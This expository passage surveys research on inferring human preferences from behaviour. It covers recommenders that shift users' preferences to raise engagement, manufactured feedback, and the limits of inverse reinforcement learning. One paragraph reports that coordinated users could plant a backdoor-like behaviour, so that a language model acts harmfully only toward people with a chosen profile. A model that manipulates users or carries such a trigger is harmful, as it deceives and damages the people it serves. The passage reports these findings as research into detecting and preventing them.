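If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, it loses 100 on the action that converts him and gains 100 on each later action. Over $H$ actions, this beats leaving him alone when $-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H$, which holds when $H$ is at least 3. If the system instead judges every action by Bob's final preferences, his original objection doesn't count, so converting him scores higher even with a single action.

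Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement resemble the first rule, because they add up reactions as they happen. Standard chatbot training is closer to judging by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has persuaded them of something, their rating already reflects the change.

Judging by initial preferences can trap people, though it may seem safer. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system following this rule would keep him that way, even though he would have returned to his original outlook if left alone. Judging by uninfluenced preferences allows for that natural change, but it can still go wrong. Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. A system following either rule would push him into it and keep pushing after he has become unhappy.

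Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. She is tired and doesn't want her fitness app to nudge her, but if it does, she exercises, feels better and is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. We can't distinguish the two cases by later approval, because both people give it. The Google users who kept Bing after a paid trial also approved afterwards. Their change of mind looks more like learning than manipulation, but that judgement depends on how it happened as well as on what they chose.

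Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person it could produce would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob but also forbids nudging Diana.

### Estimating preferences without the system's influence

Nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the recommender they used. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, approximate this with the preferences people would develop if recommendations were random. They train a model on past recommendations and choices, then use it to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.

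They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were more predictable if they held certain preferences. Moving users towards those preferences made them easier to engage. The table shows the value of the recommended items by three standards. The penalised recommender was designed to do well by all three, while the others accounted only for current preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Uninfluenced preferences |
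|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored best of the three by current preferences. It scored worst by the other two standards because it had changed its users to suit what it showed them. The penalty largely prevented this, as expected, since it directly rewarded doing well by those two standards. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but the score by current preferences fell by about 30%.

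These results used the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers had to estimate those preferences, they overrated the unpenalised long-term recommender, scoring it 1.28 instead of −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences. The estimates still ranked it below the penalised one overall. Real users' preferences would be harder to model. Random recommendations also influence people, since a user who would never have looked for conspiracy theories might come across them in a random feed.

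### Feedback manufactured by outsiders

Approval can also come from fake accounts, or from real people who agree to vote together. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and a share $\varepsilon$ of them is manufactured, the simple average moves by at most $\varepsilon$. Ten false ratings among 10,000 shift it by at most 0.001. But if an item has ten genuine ratings that average 0.4, ten false ratings of 1 raise the average to 0.7. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to manipulate, and there are many such items because few people rate anything.

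A recommender may then show the item to more people and collect real clicks that seem to confirm the false ratings. If the false ratings improve the platform's measure of success, as in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, the platform may also have little reason to investigate.

Williams and colleagues include strategic feedback from malicious users among the reasons that ratings can mislead. They warn that users could train a language model to behave harmfully only with people who match their profile, and compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue. Their experiments didn't involve a deliberate campaign, but the concern is plausible because the model learned to target people from a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour, and in a separate test it learned from a group as small as 2% of users.

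Several methods for finding unintended signals work badly against organised groups. Denoising may miss coordinated purchases because they reinforce one another and the model soon learns them as normal behaviour. A group can also supply as much repeated evidence as a system requires.

Detection therefore requires comparing accounts with one another. If two accounts each rate 20 items chosen at random from 10,000, they will have only 0.04 items in common on average. When many accounts have rated several of the same items, especially at about the same time, they deserve a closer look. However, fans of the same author also rate the same books, often in the week a new one comes out. A platform can also compare public ratings with those from a small, random panel of verified users. A large gap is a reason to investigate, although people who volunteer ratings may have stronger opinions than the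 panel.

A chatbot developer can check the answer as well as the accounts that rated it. A filter like the one Williams and colleagues used could discard a thumbs-up for an openly harmful answer, whoever gave it. It would be less useful against a campaign to reward something subtler, such as favourable mentions of a product, because each answer looks harmless on its own.

Even a perfect detector of fake accounts would miss some coordinated voting. Members of a fan club may all agree to rate a song they sincerely love. Each rating may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat these fans as a random sample of listeners.

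## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what was intended

Most of the methods described so far rely on something besides the act itself, such as a later rating or a goal that the researchers already know. Such extra evidence would be necessary even if a record showed what a person would do in every possible situation.

### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person with three functions:

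- The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the person wants.
- The policy $\pi$ gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything about how the person chooses, including skill, habits and biases.

The person's behaviour is therefore $\pi = p(R)$. The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and wants to recover $R$. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

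For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner makes the two compatible. A planner $p$ that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Compatible pairs also come in opposites. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

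$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Any record of behaviour that fits a person who wants $R$ and chooses sensibly also fits a person who wants the exact opposite and always chooses badly.

### An example with two actions

Suppose a viewer finishes a video at ten in the evening and can play another or stop. They play another. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of playing | Value of stopping | How the viewer chooses |
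|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to watch | 1 | −1 | Takes the better option |
| Wants to stop, but is perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| Has no preference | 0 | 0 | Always plays another, out of habit |
| Wants to stop, but is impulsive | −1 | 1 | Takes whatever appeals at that moment |

To help, an app should play the next video in the first case and close in the second and fourth. The perverse viewer sounds absurd, but has the same wishes and behaves the same way as the impulsive viewer, who is quite ordinary.

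Observing the viewer on more evenings does not help. Suppose the viewer plays another video on 73% of them. The noisy-rational model predicts this rate from the first row's values if $\beta$ is 0.5 and from the second row's values if $\beta$ is −0.5, because only the product of $\beta$ and the values matters. A habit of playing another video 73% of the time, with no preference, fits too. Any given record is equally likely under all three explanations, so no record can change their relative odds. An observer who starts out thinking the first is 99 times as likely as the second will still think so after a million evenings.

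Guessing wrong can lead to a large loss. With these values, the wrong action loses 2 units. Tossing a coin loses 1 unit on average, whichever action is right, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result that, without assumptions about the planner, any system's loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

Behaviour can be ambiguous even when the agent is rational. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. Her hand is strong, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. If Alice wants the money, she has concluded from her cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she has concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with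 a different belief about who will win. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the role of beliefs, and points out that behaviour also only partly determines an agent's picture of the world.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Suppose a program of a million bits produces the person's whole policy. A few extra lines turn it into any of these compatible pairs:

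- The planner always follows the policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reward function is the negative of the previous one.

Any compatible pair can generate the policy with almost no extra code, by applying its planner to its reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, and these three pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. But they are useless, because in the first the person wants nothing, and in the second they want everything they do, including their slips.

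The true explanation and its opposite are also about equally complex, because reversing both parts takes only a couple of minus signs. A strict preference for short programs might still favour one by a few bits, but which one would depend on the programming language, not the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that an explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than these three. It would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is less secure because the behaviour is complicated too, and an account of someone's biases might be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, the reversed version of that account would be nearly as short.

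Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Accounting for a program's running time doesn't rule out the useless pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would rule out all three, but would allow mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

### Longer records of the same life

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove a narrower limit for an assistant that has an archive of someone's diaries and messages. Suppose that two possible worlds produce exactly the same archives, but the right action is $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. The assistant has the same evidence in both, so its probability of choosing $a_0$, call it $q_0$, is the same in both, and so is its probability $q_1$ of choosing $a_1$. Since

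$$q_0 + q_1 \le 1$$

at least one of them is no more than a half. In the worse world, the assistant is therefore wrong at least half the time, however long the archive is.

In their example, a diarist is thinking about joining a church and could join, decline or postpone. Two possible worlds share every message and recorded feeling, and differ only in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. If one world is nine times as likely as the other, an assistant that always assumes the more likely world will be wrong only 10% of the time on average, but every time in the less likely one.

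Alpay and Alpay also ran a small test of repetition, giving a small language model 32 invented cases, each with two versions of a yes-or-no question. With clearly labelled records, the model answered 45 of the 64 questions correctly. With five added copies of an assistant's summary that contradicted the original record, it answered 32 correctly, no better than guessing. The copies added no evidence, and their labels identified the record they came from.

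This limit is easier to overcome than the planner result, because the archive doesn't record everything the diarist would do. The diarist might answer a direct question differently in the two worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person would respond to any question, so asking would add no information.

### Known biases and the tempted diner

One way around the problem is to include a model of how people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, in which the appeal of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A reward worth $U$ that arrives after $d$ steps is valued at $U/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures the person's impatience.

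Their diner, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. These invented values, with $k = 1$, show how that can happen:

| Where Alice is | Doughnuts, worth 4 | Café, worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 steps away: 4/4 = 1.0 | 5 steps away: 10/6 = 1.7 |
| At the shop door | 0 steps away: 4/1 = 4.0 | 2 steps away: 10/3 = 3.3 |

Alice prefers the café until she reaches the door of the doughnut shop. Another diner, Beth, has the same tastes but knows how she would react there, so she takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop. On this route the café counts as 10/8, or 1.25, which is still more than the doughnuts count for at the start.

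The routes carry information that the final choices do not. Another doughnut shop was nearer Alice's starting point, so someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone there. When Evans and colleagues gave their system three trips by one diner, two that ended with doughnuts and one that took the long route to the café, it inferred a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the long walk as random error.

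Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the diner preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven points, that is not clearly a majority. When people knew nothing about Alice's earlier choices, they more often suggested that she did not know about the nearer shop, or liked the second one better, than that she had given in to temptation.

This approach assumes that the right bias is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and misses the deadline. A system that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A system can also infer the wrong preference if it is mistaken about which options were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the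 example of a shopper who buys the product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot without this information learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, such a mistake makes the system learn the opposite of what the person wants.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a hole with different rewards nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and so reveals which one is larger.

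### Learning biases from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people navigating small maps. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or too confident or cautious. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind of person turned goals into actions, and the researchers then used it to infer goals from actions. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

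| What the method knew or assumed | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| The goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No goals, but people plan almost perfectly | 86.4% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| No goals and no assumption about planning | 2.6% |

The last method had the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It scored 2.6% for every kind of person, which suggests that the goals it inferred were unrelated to people's behaviour. The network probably accounted for all the actions by itself, like the planner that ignores its reward function.

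The second method began with a network that imitated a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the data. The mild assumption that people plan almost perfectly was enough to rule out the perverse explanations. That assumption would be less safe for a viewer who gives in to impulse on most evenings.

Learning from known goals did best overall, but it did worse than the noisy-rational assumption for people who were overconfident and also made random errors (79.2% against 84.1%). The network lost some reward because it only approximated planning. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation obtained 98.1% of the reward and the learned version 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks would reduce it.

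The method also assumes that people make the same mistakes whether or not the researcher knows their goal. But someone might plan carefully in an experiment and act on impulse at home. The studies that used acts with known purposes to fit a person's reliability, or a robot's confidence in a push, made a similar assumption.

### Asking and intervening

The simplest way to tell the diarist's two worlds apart is to ask. If people answer correctly 90% of the time in either world, an assistant that follows their answer will be wrong 10% of the time in each. But if their answers are no better than a coin toss, the assistant will again be wrong half the time.

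Alpay and Alpay therefore require the answers to be reliable, which is an assumption about the planner. A policy covers what people say as well as what they do, so a person who wants the opposite and always misreports it fits the answers equally well. Hardly anyone behaves like that, but more people claim to want serious news because they think they should, and they make the assumption risky.

Another option is to change the situation, as with the suggested breaks for video viewers, and record how the person responds. This assumes that the change does not alter what they want, as Goldin and Reck assumed about defaults.

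### Whether the mistakes are the hard part

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that describing people's mistakes is the central difficulty in learning preferences from behaviour. A system with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do could imitate that person perfectly. To help them do better than they would alone, it would also have to know which parts of the table are mistakes, and it can't learn that by predicting behaviour more accurately.

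Shah and colleagues' results support this. For the people who planned perfectly, the method with no assumptions predicted 72.4% of their actions on new maps, while the version that began with a near-perfect planner predicted 63.6%. But the goals inferred by the more accurate method were almost useless, so a developer who chose between the two by testing their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

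The usual objection is that people infer one another's intentions from behaviour all the time. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that we can recognise others' goals even when their actions fail, and they built a system that does so by modelling people as planners with limited foresight. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people's judgements about one another often match, but conclude that this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that a machine would need these assumptions too.

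The shared assumptions are probably enough in many everyday cases. Nobody seriously suggests that a person who pushes a coffee cup down wants it higher. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The shared assumptions are less help with the late-night viewer, because people disagree about whether the plan or the impulse was the mistake.

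### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody is likely to have a perfect model of human error, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, so it matters how much harm a small mistake in the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved both a discouraging and an encouraging result. A tiny error in the model can ruin the inferred reward if it falls on exactly the actions in the data. But under a smoothness condition, which rules out such contrived cases and which many natural biases satisfy,

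$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Their tests with simulated and real people agreed with this.

This supports the practical reply if the model is already close. The formula measures the model's error at the person's true reward, so checking that error requires some cases where the researcher knows what people want.

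Even with a perfect model of how someone chooses, behaviour determines the reward only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. Roughly, if a game gave players points for entering a room and took the points back when they left, the players would have no reason to play differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that observing people in sufficiently different environments makes the learned reward usable in new ones. This does not help when we don't know how the person chooses, because the perverse viewer would choose perversely in every environment.

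*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of how a person chooses is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model mistakes in detail, but only limit how much each person could lose through them and keep every reward function that respects all the limits. Suppose a viewer plays another video on 80% of evenings, and the limit is an average loss of 0.1 per evening. If stopping were better by $\Delta$, the viewer would lose $0.8\Delta$ on average, so $\Delta$ could be at most 0.125. If playing were better by $\Delta$, they would lose only $0.2\Delta$, so $\Delta$ could be as large as 0.5. A second viewer with the same tastes and limit stops on 90% of evenings. That viewer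 would lose $0.9\Delta$ if playing were better, so its advantage could be at most about 0.11. Taken together, these limits mean that the choice makes little difference to either viewer.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people can only narrow the range of possible rewards, and that with enough variety the method can work even if nobody chooses well. They also construct cases where a noisy-rational model keeps a fixed error while the limit on their own method's error becomes as small as they like. But the method can never rule out a reward that is the same for every action in every situation, because no choice loses anything under it, so a further rule is needed to exclude it. The limits on how much people lose by their choices also have to come from outside the record of behaviour. If the first viewer's limit were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the same behaviour would be consistent with stopping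 being a full unit better, and a limit that is too low could exclude what the person really wants.
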